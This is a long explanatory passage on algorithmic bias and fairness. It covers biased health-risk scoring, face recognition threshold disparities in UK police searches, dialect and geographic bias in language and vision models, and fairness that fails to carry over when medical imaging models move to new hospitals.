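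*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the algorithm had learned this difference correctly. If Black and White patients with the same score had been equally sick, the Black share of automatically selected patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

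Evaluating the algorithm separately for each group against its own label would have missed the problem. It was well calibrated for both, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared how many illnesses those patients had. They then worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Any label that records what an institution did, such as whom it treated, arrested or promoted, can introduce bias in the same way.

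### Measurement that works less well for some people

Sometimes the labels are fine but the inputs are worse for one group. For example, one program that outlines skin lesions in photographs scored 0.904 on light skin and 0.744 on dark skin, where 1 means its outline matches a reference outline exactly and 0 means the two don't overlap. Doctors use a lesion's size and border to help judge whether it is dangerous. A diagnostic model that relied on these outlines would therefore have poorer information about dark-skinned patients and make more mistakes on them, even if its own training were flawless.

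Lighting and cameras can also cause unequal errors in face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can under-expose dark-skinned people or over-expose fair-skinned ones, and that a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at an awkward angle. Both problems make the system more likely to miss a true match. Better lighting or an adjustable camera can fix them, and may be much cheaper than a new model. However, NIST finds that false matches between different people differ by group even when image quality is excellent.

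### Proxies

A proxy such as postcode can produce unequal decisions even when a model isn't given race or sex. Suppose 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and a lender's model uses only the applicant's postcode. It treats applicants with the same postcode alike, and approves 60% of applicants from the north and 40% from the south. Group A's approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%, and group B's is 44%. Group B's rate is 79% of group A's, just below the four-fifths threshold.

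If past decisions favoured one group, training rewards the model for finding proxies for group membership that help it reproduce those decisions. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool for ranking job applicants. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a chess club. Amazon's engineers could make the tool ignore those terms, but they could not be sure that it used no other proxies for gender. Images may contain no obvious item to remove. For example, models can detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray and may use it as a shortcut.

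Some proxies for a demographic group have legitimate uses. A postcode, for example, may also help an insurer estimate flood risk. Deciding whether to keep a proxy requires knowing what it contributes to the prediction apart from its link to the group.

### Where somebody sets the threshold

Many systems compute a score and act only when it exceeds a threshold. In face recognition, the score measures how similar two photographs are. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more true ones. Most systems use the same threshold for everyone because, as NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* points out, they usually cannot adjust to the person in the photograph. If pairs of strangers in one group tend to get higher scores than pairs in another, a single threshold will produce more false matches in the first group.

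British police forces search a national database of about 19 million photographs of people in police custody. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of Cognitec's algorithm, which the police use for these searches. The laboratory had photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 reference photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. In 3,513 searches, the person was among the reference photographs, and the laboratory counted how often the algorithm found them. In another 3,914, the person was absent, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

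| | True matches found at 0.9 | True matches found at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.9 | False positive rate at 0.85 | False positive rate at 0.8 | False positive rate at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
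| Black men | 83.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm produced no false positives but missed about 13% of true matches for Black people and 2% for Asian people. At 0.8, it found nearly all the true matches in every group, but the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and almost zero for White people. The same software could therefore look fair or unfair depending on the threshold and which error the evaluator counted.

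Asian people had more false positives than White people at a threshold of 0.8 and fewer missed matches at 0.9, which fits the explanation that their scores were shifted upward throughout. Thresholds of 0.85 for Asian people and 0.8 for White people would have made the results nearly equal. The algorithm had higher rates of both errors for Black people than for White people, so it must also have been worse at telling Black people apart, and a different threshold would only partly have helped.

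Some of the ratios are less certain than they look. The false positive rate at 0.8 was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for White women, so newspapers reported that the error was almost 100 times as common for Black women. White women probably accounted for about 800 of the searches, so 0.1% represents roughly one false positive, and one more would have halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, because chance could hardly produce such different rates.

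Documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs were warned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the laboratory's report came out. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%.

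Some of those lost leads would have been correct and others would have pointed to innocent people, and the documents don't give the proportions. In the laboratory's test, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven true matches in 100. But the laboratory used good photographs, and true matches from blurred CCTV images probably score lower, so the police may have lost a much larger share.

The authorities refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% at the police's setting when the right person is in the database. The laboratory's figures were 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so the police probably use 0.8 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large.

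The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. Independent tests found that it can run at settings with no significant differences between groups. The Home Office planned to trial the new algorithm in operation in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to investigate how the old one was used. In the meantime, it relied on trained officers to check every match.

False positives are also likely to be more common in the real database than in the test. When they are rare, their rate grows roughly in proportion to the number of reference photographs, a rule the laboratory applies in another police evaluation. The national database is about 105 times as large as the test set, so at a threshold of 0.85, the overall rate would rise from 0.2% to about 20%, even if the photographs were as good as the laboratory's. At 0.9, where the test produced no false positives, the real database might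 still produce some.

A false positive harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. Which people are falsely matched depends partly on whose faces the police search for. When the laboratory gave each group equal weight, at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and White men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales, the figures were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of faces to search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. But White men made up 69% of those arrests and Black women 1%, so Black women were still heavily over-represented among the false matches relative to their share of the searches.

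### How large are the gaps in current face recognition?

The Cognitec algorithm is not among the best available, so its results may make the problem look worse than it is. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. Systems have become much more accurate since then, but large relative gaps persist.

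The Federation of American Scientists analysed the face recognition results that NIST published in March 2025. Among the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The best system wrongly matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) reports a smaller but still substantial gap for another algorithm, which wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 20 to 35 and one in 1,550 pairs of West African men of the same age. NIST updated its results again in September 2026, and *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the ranking of the best systems had changed but the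 disparities remained.

These ratios have several weaknesses. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity, and countries may differ in their cameras or in how often officials attach the wrong name to a photograph, which can make a correct match look false. Ratios for narrow groups, such as West African women over 65, also rest on less data. The chief scientist of a leading face-recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. The company has an interest in a low figure, but its customers' photographs do differ from NIST's.

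The mix of reference photographs also affects the results. In one of NIST's examples of database searches, false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The database contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match with someone similar. The remaining factor of about 60 is due to the algorithm. With another algorithm in the same set of examples, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, which shows that a 200-fold gap is avoidable.

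The Federation of American Scientists followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their face recognition software. The relative gaps in error rates by region, sex and age all shrank over time at Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing, but grew at SenseTime. A relative gap matters more when errors are common. If a phone unlocks for the wrong person once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, few people will care. In searches with poor photographs, where errors are frequent, the same ratio could mean many more wrongful investigations.

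The direction of the bias also varies. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a test with the same 401 people, this time walking past cameras in London. At a threshold used in some police operations, the Corsight system recognised Black men most often (94%) and White men least often (86%). The Cognitec algorithm, at a threshold of 0.9, had missed more Black men than any other group.

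The difference for Corsight was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. The laboratory also found no significant differences between groups in Corsight's false alerts at that threshold, but only three people triggered one, too few to reveal anything but a very large gap. At lower thresholds, where there were more false alerts, the differences became significant.

Error rates also vary with age. In NIST's data, people over 65 have more false matches than young adults. But in the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.8, people over 41 had a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 5.2% for people in their twenties. The reference photographs may partly explain this difference, because the older people in them spanned a wider range of ages, so each older face had fewer close matches.

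### Hiring tools favour different groups

Hiring audits usually compare outcomes instead of errors, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Researchers usually run a counterfactual test, changing the name on a CV to suggest another sex or race. Since the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference in outcomes must come from the name.

Amazon's tool penalised women, and so did some later systems. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used language models to rank CVs by how closely they matched a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

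Chatbots that score or choose between applicants tend to favour women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 artificial CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores than White men. Karvonen and Marks (2025) also found a preference for women when they added realistic details about the employer, and audits of language models in 2026 found the same preference. An employer therefore can't assume that a tool is biased in the traditional direction, or that an audit of one product applies to another. The same model may also favour different groups depending on whether it ranks CVs or scores them one at a time.

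A tool can also do more harm when many employers use it. Suppose someone applies to five employers and has a 50% chance of passing each one's screening. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all five use the same tool and it gives the applicant the same score each time, the chance is 50%. Each employer still rejects half its applicants, so none can see the difference in its own figures.

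If a hiring tool shared by many employers is slightly harsher on one group, its members will meet the same disadvantage at each employer, and applying elsewhere won't help them much. Stanford researchers have studied this outcome in screening tools and call it systemic rejection. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern outside hiring in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, which examined commercial models for text, images and speech. Every available model failed on some of the same people, and when one model improved, most of the benefit went to people whom another model already classified correctly.

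### What a gap does not prove

If a model treats two CVs differently when they differ only in the applicant's demographic group, that is good evidence of bias. Error rates for real groups are harder to interpret, because even the best possible predictor can do worse on one group when the groups' data differ, as Pfohl and colleagues showed.

Suppose a test for a disease gives some patients a clear result and others an ambiguous one. The best possible prediction is wrong 5% of the time when the result is clear and 40% of the time when it is ambiguous, whichever group the patient belongs to. In group A, 90% of patients have clear results, so the error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. In group B, only 60% do, so the error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. No model that uses this test alone could do better for group B. A developer could make the rates equal by giving group A worse predictions,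 but this would not help either group.

To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues suggest weighting one group's cases so that they resemble the other's, much as importance weighting does for a new setting. If group B had group A's mix of results, its error rate would also be 8.5%, so the whole gap comes from the mix. If a gap had remained, the model would have been doing worse on group B's patients than on comparable patients in group A. The evaluator must decide which differences to adjust for, and the method can mislead if the data leaves out part of a group.

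Evaluators still have strong reason to treat a gap as a warning. A patient in group B has a 19% chance of a wrong prediction whatever the cause, and a doctor who acts on that prediction needs to know this. Adjusting for a difference between the groups can also hide the fault that produced it. Group B's results may be ambiguous because the test's designers tried it mainly on group A, or because the camera under-exposes darker skin. The predictor is the best possible only for the inputs it receives, so a better test or camera could reduce group B's errors without changing the model's design. An evaluator who finds a gap should therefore investigate why the groups differ before concluding that the gap can't be reduced.

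## Why do results differ between countries and regions?

Researchers use "geographic bias" for three different problems. A model can make more mistakes on the same task, such as recognising a stove, in one country than in another. It can lack local information, such as what people in Ethiopia eat at a particular festival. It can also interpret an input correctly but rate it less favourably because of its country of origin or dialect.

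Each problem needs its own test, because a model can pass one and fail the other two. To find lower accuracy, evaluators need labelled examples from every country they compare. To find missing knowledge, they need questions whose answers local people have supplied or checked. To find less favourable judgement, they can run a counterfactual test that changes only the dialect or the name of the country.

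### Where training images come from

Many image models learn from pictures and captions that developers collected from the web, usually without any record of where the pictures came from. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used the captions to estimate which country each picture came from. They sampled up to a million captions for each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, kitchens, cars and wedding dresses, from three large English-language collections. A language model picked out any place names in the captions. Because a name like "Cambridge" could refer to a place in England or Massachusetts, the model was given possible matches from a geographical database and chose the most likely country. Another model removed pictures that did not show the subject. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries it should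 have, and 91% of its answers were right.

In the English part of LAION, the public collection of web images described earlier, 77.2% of the captions that named a place referred to places in 15 countries. Across all three collections, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share of the LAION captions had a correlation of 0.84 with the size of its economy and only 0.26 with its population. The shares also varied with language, and South America's rose to 26.4% in Spanish captions.

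The method excludes the 55.1% of LAION captions that name no place. That share was 83% for kitchens and 20% for flags, so the estimates for home interiors are based on a small and possibly unusual minority of pictures. People may be more likely to name a place when advertising a hotel or sharing holiday photographs than when showing their own kitchen. A country can also have many pictures that show little of its daily life. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges.

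### How the common version becomes the standard

Houses, soap and weddings look different from place to place. Suppose 95 of every 100 training pictures captioned "house" show a detached building with a pitched roof, and five show flat-roofed houses of mud brick. Many vision-language models turn both pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and training brings each picture's list closer to its caption's list. Because most of the "house" pictures show pitched roofs, the list for the word "house" ends up close to the lists for those pictures.

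The model then labels a new picture with the word whose list is nearest. A house with a slightly unusual roof will still be nearest to "house", but a mud-brick one may be nearer to "shed" or "ruin". The more a house differs from the common version, the more likely this error is. The correct label is "house" in every case, so this is an example of covariate shift.

Captions can make the problem worse. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work finding that web pictures of African countries often reflect Western perspectives. A visitor may caption a picture "hut" when the building's owner would have written "house".

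In 2019, DeVries and colleagues tested object-recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items in homes at different income levels around the world. The systems did worse on items from poorer homes. Soap, for example, was difficult because it is often a bar in poorer homes and a bottled liquid in richer ones. A later study found that CLIP, a widely used model trained on web images, was also less accurate on images from poorer homes.

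A model can also exaggerate the most common version of something in its training pictures. Basu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early image generator trained on LAION images with English captions, to generate cars in India. The results tended to look old and dilapidated, even though the real pictures of Indian cars were much more varied. A better mix of training pictures may therefore not be enough on its own.

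### Accents and dialects

Speech recognition accuracy is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the speaker said. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) checked whether gaps in error rate between accents have shrunk. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream American, with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

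The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers compared with southern British ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. It narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. One was the set with the Irish speakers, where the gap widened back to its average for the whole period in the latest releases. In the other, even the system that handled Vietnamese accents best had a gap of 10 points.

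These figures are for the accent with the most errors, so most speakers face a smaller gap. With only 16 systems, the study could also have missed a moderate improvement. Its most dramatic result is a rise of 65 points in the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. That rise is the difference between an OpenAI system and the next one in order of release, a Meta system meant to cover over 1,000 languages. It is less alarming than it sounds because users of the OpenAI system did not have to switch to Meta's.

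Metzger and colleagues argue that the gaps persist because of the tests developers choose. The technical reports for these systems contain 61 evaluations, and only 12 of them accounted for accents. Mainstream American English was always included. A developer could therefore release a system without noticing that it had become much worse for some speakers.

Transcription errors can affect decisions about people. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the interviewing tool HireVue transcribes and scores job applicants' recorded answers, and a researcher at Cornell Tech said that many of the largest US companies use it. HireVue told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on what is relevant to the job. But a score that depends on a transcript can be only as fair as the transcript. In a 400-word answer, a word error rate of 5% means about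 20 errors, and a rate of 15% about 60.

Dialect can also reduce a model's accuracy on written text. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in non-standard dialects of English, and language models' accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three features explained most of the loss in several dialects: the word "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there", as in "it's a shop on the corner".

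Some gaps are small. In one comparison from *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), accuracy on spoken multiple-choice questions ranged from 78.8% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian accents. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by as much as 5.3 points, so the order could matter more than the accent. But these are three widely spoken varieties of English, and the result may not extend to the accents that were recognized least accurately in the speech-recognition study.

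### Missing local knowledge

A model can recognise an object in a picture without knowing what people in a particular place do with it. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on everyday life in 16 regions, including food, sport and family customs. Each of the 21,782 questions had three versions, all in English with four options. In the first, the model chose the right item for a region, and in the second, it chose the right region for an item. The third was the same as the second, but with an AI-generated picture instead of the item's name. The table gives the models' average accuracy for ten of the regions, and guessing would score 25%.

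| Region | Choose the item | Choose the region | Choose the region from a picture | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 77.4% | 80.9% | 74.4% |
| United Kingdom | 66.0% | 70.0% | 81.2% | 72.4% |
| China | 61.9% | 67.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
| South Korea | 58.6% | 67.0% | 78.2% | 67.9% |
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 61.8% |
| Greece | 54.4% | 48.4% | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| West Java | 44.2% | 44.3% | 59.3% | 49.2% |
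| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 37.5% | 64.7% | 48.6% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 36.8% | 53.3% | 46.9% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 35.5% | 55.5% | 46.8% |

Greece ranked only in the middle, 15 points behind the United States. A country's overall score can also hide regional differences. The models scored 12.5 points lower on West Java than on Indonesia as a whole. China's high ranking may partly reflect that five of the 12 models came from Chinese developers.

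The size of the gap depends heavily on how the question is asked. The United States was 15 points ahead of North Korea when the models chose an item and 42 points ahead when they chose a region. This may be because an uncertain model tends to pick a familiar country, which would raise its score on American questions and lower it on North Korean ones, even if its knowledge of both were equally poor. Accuracy also varied between models. GPT-4o, the best of the 12, answered 92% of the picture questions correctly, compared with an average of 70%.

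Social norms are harder for models than facts about food or sport. In Japan, a plate decorated with four fish can be an offensive gift because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while one with three fish is harmless. The correct answer for the same picture can therefore differ between countries, which is concept shift. More pictures of plates would not help a model that had never learned the custom.

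For *NORMVIZ*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) built 3,272 pairs of pictures like these for 16 countries. People from each country checked the pairs. Given the name of the country, a model had to classify each picture as culturally significant, offensive or neutral, and it scored a point only if it got both pictures in a pair right. Random guessing would succeed on about 11% of pairs. The researchers also tested models with a written description added to each picture, and with the description alone. The table shows four of the 21 models.

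| Model | Picture only | Picture and description | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0% | 30.8% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 37.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 19.6% | 28.1% | 40.2% |

All four models did better with a description, so part of the difficulty was seeing the relevant detail. But even with descriptions, which gave the models a hint by mentioning that detail, the best score was below half. The models must also have lacked knowledge of the norms or been unable to apply it. Some errors may come from the categories, because the line between a significant gesture and a neutral one is not always sharp, although the researchers discarded pairs on which the local annotators could not reach a majority.

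Scores were lowest for sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and South-East Asia, and higher for Western Europe, Argentina and Brazil. Yerukola and colleagues narrowed this gap by training a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B, on 64,000 artificial pictures with explanations of the customs they showed. The model's overall score rose from 14.9% to 27.7%, with gains of 15 to 25 points in the three lowest-scoring regions and 8 to 11 points in European countries. Its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points, so developers who try this need to recheck the score for each country afterwards.

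### Less favourable judgement

A model can also read an input correctly but describe it more harshly because of the country named. In *From Charts to Fair Narratives*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) removed the country names from 100 charts. They then had six models write a summary and an opinion of each chart 60 times, naming a different country each time. Two other AI models rated the tone from 1 to 10, and their ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

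Four of the six models used significantly kinder wording for high-income countries than for low-income ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2-VL showed no significant difference overall, but Gemini's output for some charts still changed greatly depending on the country named. For example, its output praised the government when a chart of falling unemployment was labeled Australia, but called the fluctuations "alarming" when the same chart was labeled South Sudan.

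Some differences in tone could be reasonable. A falling birth rate may have different consequences in Chad and the Netherlands, so a fair model might describe it differently for each. Treating falling unemployment as good news in one country and bad news in another is much harder to justify. The significance tests show that the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the differences are. All six models are old and fairly small, so current ones may behave differently.

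Mahbub and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by adding to the instructions a sentence that said the country was working hard to improve. The share of country pairs with significantly different ratings fell from 44.5% to 24.2% for GPT-4o-mini but rose from 28.5% to 37.2% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Dialect can affect a model's judgement even when nobody mentions a country or a race. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes experiments in which language models assigned less prestigious jobs to people who wrote in African American English than to people who wrote in standard American English. In hypothetical trials, the models were also more likely to convict the writers of African American English and to sentence them to death. But the two dialects differ in both prestige and association with race, so this comparison alone can't show which one influenced the models.

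Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added two Nigerian varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but are both spoken mostly by Black people. They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Ten open-weight models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, using words such as "reliable" and "shady". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that only the dialect can explain the differences, which is right as long as the four versions match in tone as well as meaning.

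When people speak their requests, their accent may affect how helpful the reply is. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared models' advice to speakers with six English accents. In 88% of comparisons, the replies were equally respectful. But one model, LFM2-Audio, scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness with southern British speakers than with Eastern European ones. The evidence is mixed, because when an AI judge picked the best and worst replies, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American.

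Results also depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' responses varied with the speaker's accent, with higher scores for more variation. On one set of recordings, the average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. Advice also had the highest score on a second set with different accents. An employer who tested a model only on reviewing candidates would learn little about how it advises the same people once they are hired.

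## Does a model that is fair in one setting stay fair in another?

A model may have equal error rates for men and women when tested at one hospital but unequal rates at the next. Distribution shift usually changes a model's errors, but not necessarily equally for every group. Whether the model stays fair depends on what has changed and on which fairness criterion the developer used.

### Chest X-ray models at new hospitals

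*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model's ability to infer a patient's race, sex or age from a medical image is associated with unequal errors, and whether correcting the problem at one hospital also helps at others. According to the study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), the researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston, one for each combination of four tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random starting points.

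Three of the tasks were to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung. The fourth was to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong, which radiologists label "no finding". Yang and colleagues compared groups by how often the model made the mistake most likely to leave an ill person untreated. That mistake is a false negative for the three conditions and a false positive for "no finding", because there the model has called an ill patient healthy. With ordinary training, the error rate differed between age groups by as much as 30 percentage points.

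A neural network first turns an X-ray into a list of numbers and then turns the list into a diagnosis. To measure how strongly a model encoded an attribute, the researchers froze the first part and trained a new second part to predict the patient's race, sex or age from the same list. A higher AUC meant that the list contained more information about that attribute.

Models that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger error gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task and 0.59 for sex in detecting a collapsed lung. These correlations are consistent with the models using the attributes as shortcuts, but they don't prove it, because a model can encode a patient's age without using it to make a diagnosis.

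Some of the training methods were designed to prevent this. One of them, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on. Another, DANN, penalises the model when a second network can tell a patient's group from the list of numbers. In detecting an enlarged heart, ordinary models' rates of missed diagnoses differed by about 20 points between patients aged 80 or over and those aged 18 to 40. The best corrected models closed this gap with almost no loss of AUC. But in the "no finding" task, models with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration. For age, the correlation between the gap in error rates and the gap in calibration was −0.85.

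The researchers then ran the Boston models on five other collections of X-rays, including some from California, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere too, but fairness was much less predictable. When the models looked for fluid around the lungs, the gap between age groups in Boston had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap elsewhere. When they looked for a collapsed lung, the correlation for the gap between groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

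A hospital that chose the model that was fairest in Boston would therefore have made a sensible choice in about half of the combinations. The results for race are also less general than the others, because only one of the five outside datasets included data on race.

### Splitting a new gap into its parts

When a gap appears at a new site, Yang and colleagues split it using an identity that holds for any error rate. For women and men, it is:

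new gap = old gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

They applied it to a "no finding" model trained on CheXpert, the Californian collection, and then moved to MIMIC-CXR, the Boston one. In California, the false positive rates for women and men were about equal. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points (the published figures are rounded). A false positive from this model is a missed abnormality, so the model missed abnormalities more often in both groups, but mainly in women.

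No correction for fairness in California could have prevented this, because there was no gap there to correct. The identity gives a reason to look for what made the model perform worse on women in Boston, but it does not explain the cause, and the calculation requires correct diagnoses from Boston. The gap is also an incomplete measure of harm. If men's false positive rate had risen by 3.9 points as well, the gap would have stayed at zero while the model missed more illness in both sexes.

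### A model that got worse with age

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect in skin diagnosis. The model used photographs, age and sex to choose among 27 categories of skin condition. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases that clinics in two US states had sent to a remote dermatology service, then tested it on cases from a similar service in Colombia and from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the right category was among the model's top three.

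| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between adult age groups was about 1 point in the United States, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. *Maintaining fairness across distribution shift* (Schrouff, 2022), which summarizes an earlier version of the work, reports a gap of 16–21% at the new sites. The 16% figure seems to include Colombian children, for whom the model was right 85.3% of the time. With 314 patients in Colombia's youngest adult group and 226 in its oldest, the true gap there could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 points. The Australian and New Zealand figures are based on more than 21,000 cases, so chance cannot explain that gap.

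Testing the model only in the United States would not have revealed this problem, and neither would checking only for differences by skin colour. The largest gap between skin types was similar in both countries, at about 6 points in the United States and 5.5 in Colombia, although both datasets had few patients with the darkest skin.

Older patients had different conditions in different places, which partly explains the result. Eczema and psoriasis were more common among older women in the US data, and skin cancers were more common among those in the Australian and New Zealand data. But Schrouff and colleagues also found a difference within a single condition. Accuracy for seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, rose with age at the new sites but not in the United States. The datasets also differed in the number of photographs per case and in how doctors reached the correct answers. Biopsies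 confirmed some of the Australian and New Zealand diagnoses, while the US ones came from clinicians' opinions, so some of the measured loss may come from the stricter standard at the new sites.

The same team also tried to correct a model before moving it from general intensive-care units to cardiac units in the same hospital system. The model predicted which patients would stay more than three days. In the general units, where it was trained, its accuracy differed by about 7 points between age groups, so the researchers adjusted its outputs to satisfy equalized odds by age. The accuracy gap shrank to 0.8 points in the general units but grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units, where the gap in error rates also roughly tripled. The cardiac patients would have been better off without the correction, even though fairness guidelines usually recommend making one.

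### Which criteria survive a change in prevalence?

Some guarantees carry over under particular kinds of shift. Suppose a disease becomes rarer in one group, but ill and healthy members each still produce the same kinds of test results as before. This is label shift within groups, where P(Y|A) changes but P(X|Y,A) stays the same.

If nobody alters the model or its cut-off, its decision depends only on the input and perhaps the group. The ill members of a group have the same distribution of inputs as before, so the model flags the same share of them. The same is true of the healthy members:

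P_new(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P_old(Ŷ=1 | Y=y, A=a)

This is the true positive rate (TPR), which medical studies call sensitivity, when y = 1, and the false positive rate (FPR) when y = 0. Neither rate has changed in any group, so if each was equal across groups before the shift, it still is. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that this kind of shift always preserves equalized odds.

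The selection rate, which is the share of the whole group that the model flags, mixes ill and healthy people in proportion to the group's prevalence, π:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

Precision also depends on prevalence, as the earlier formula for it showed.

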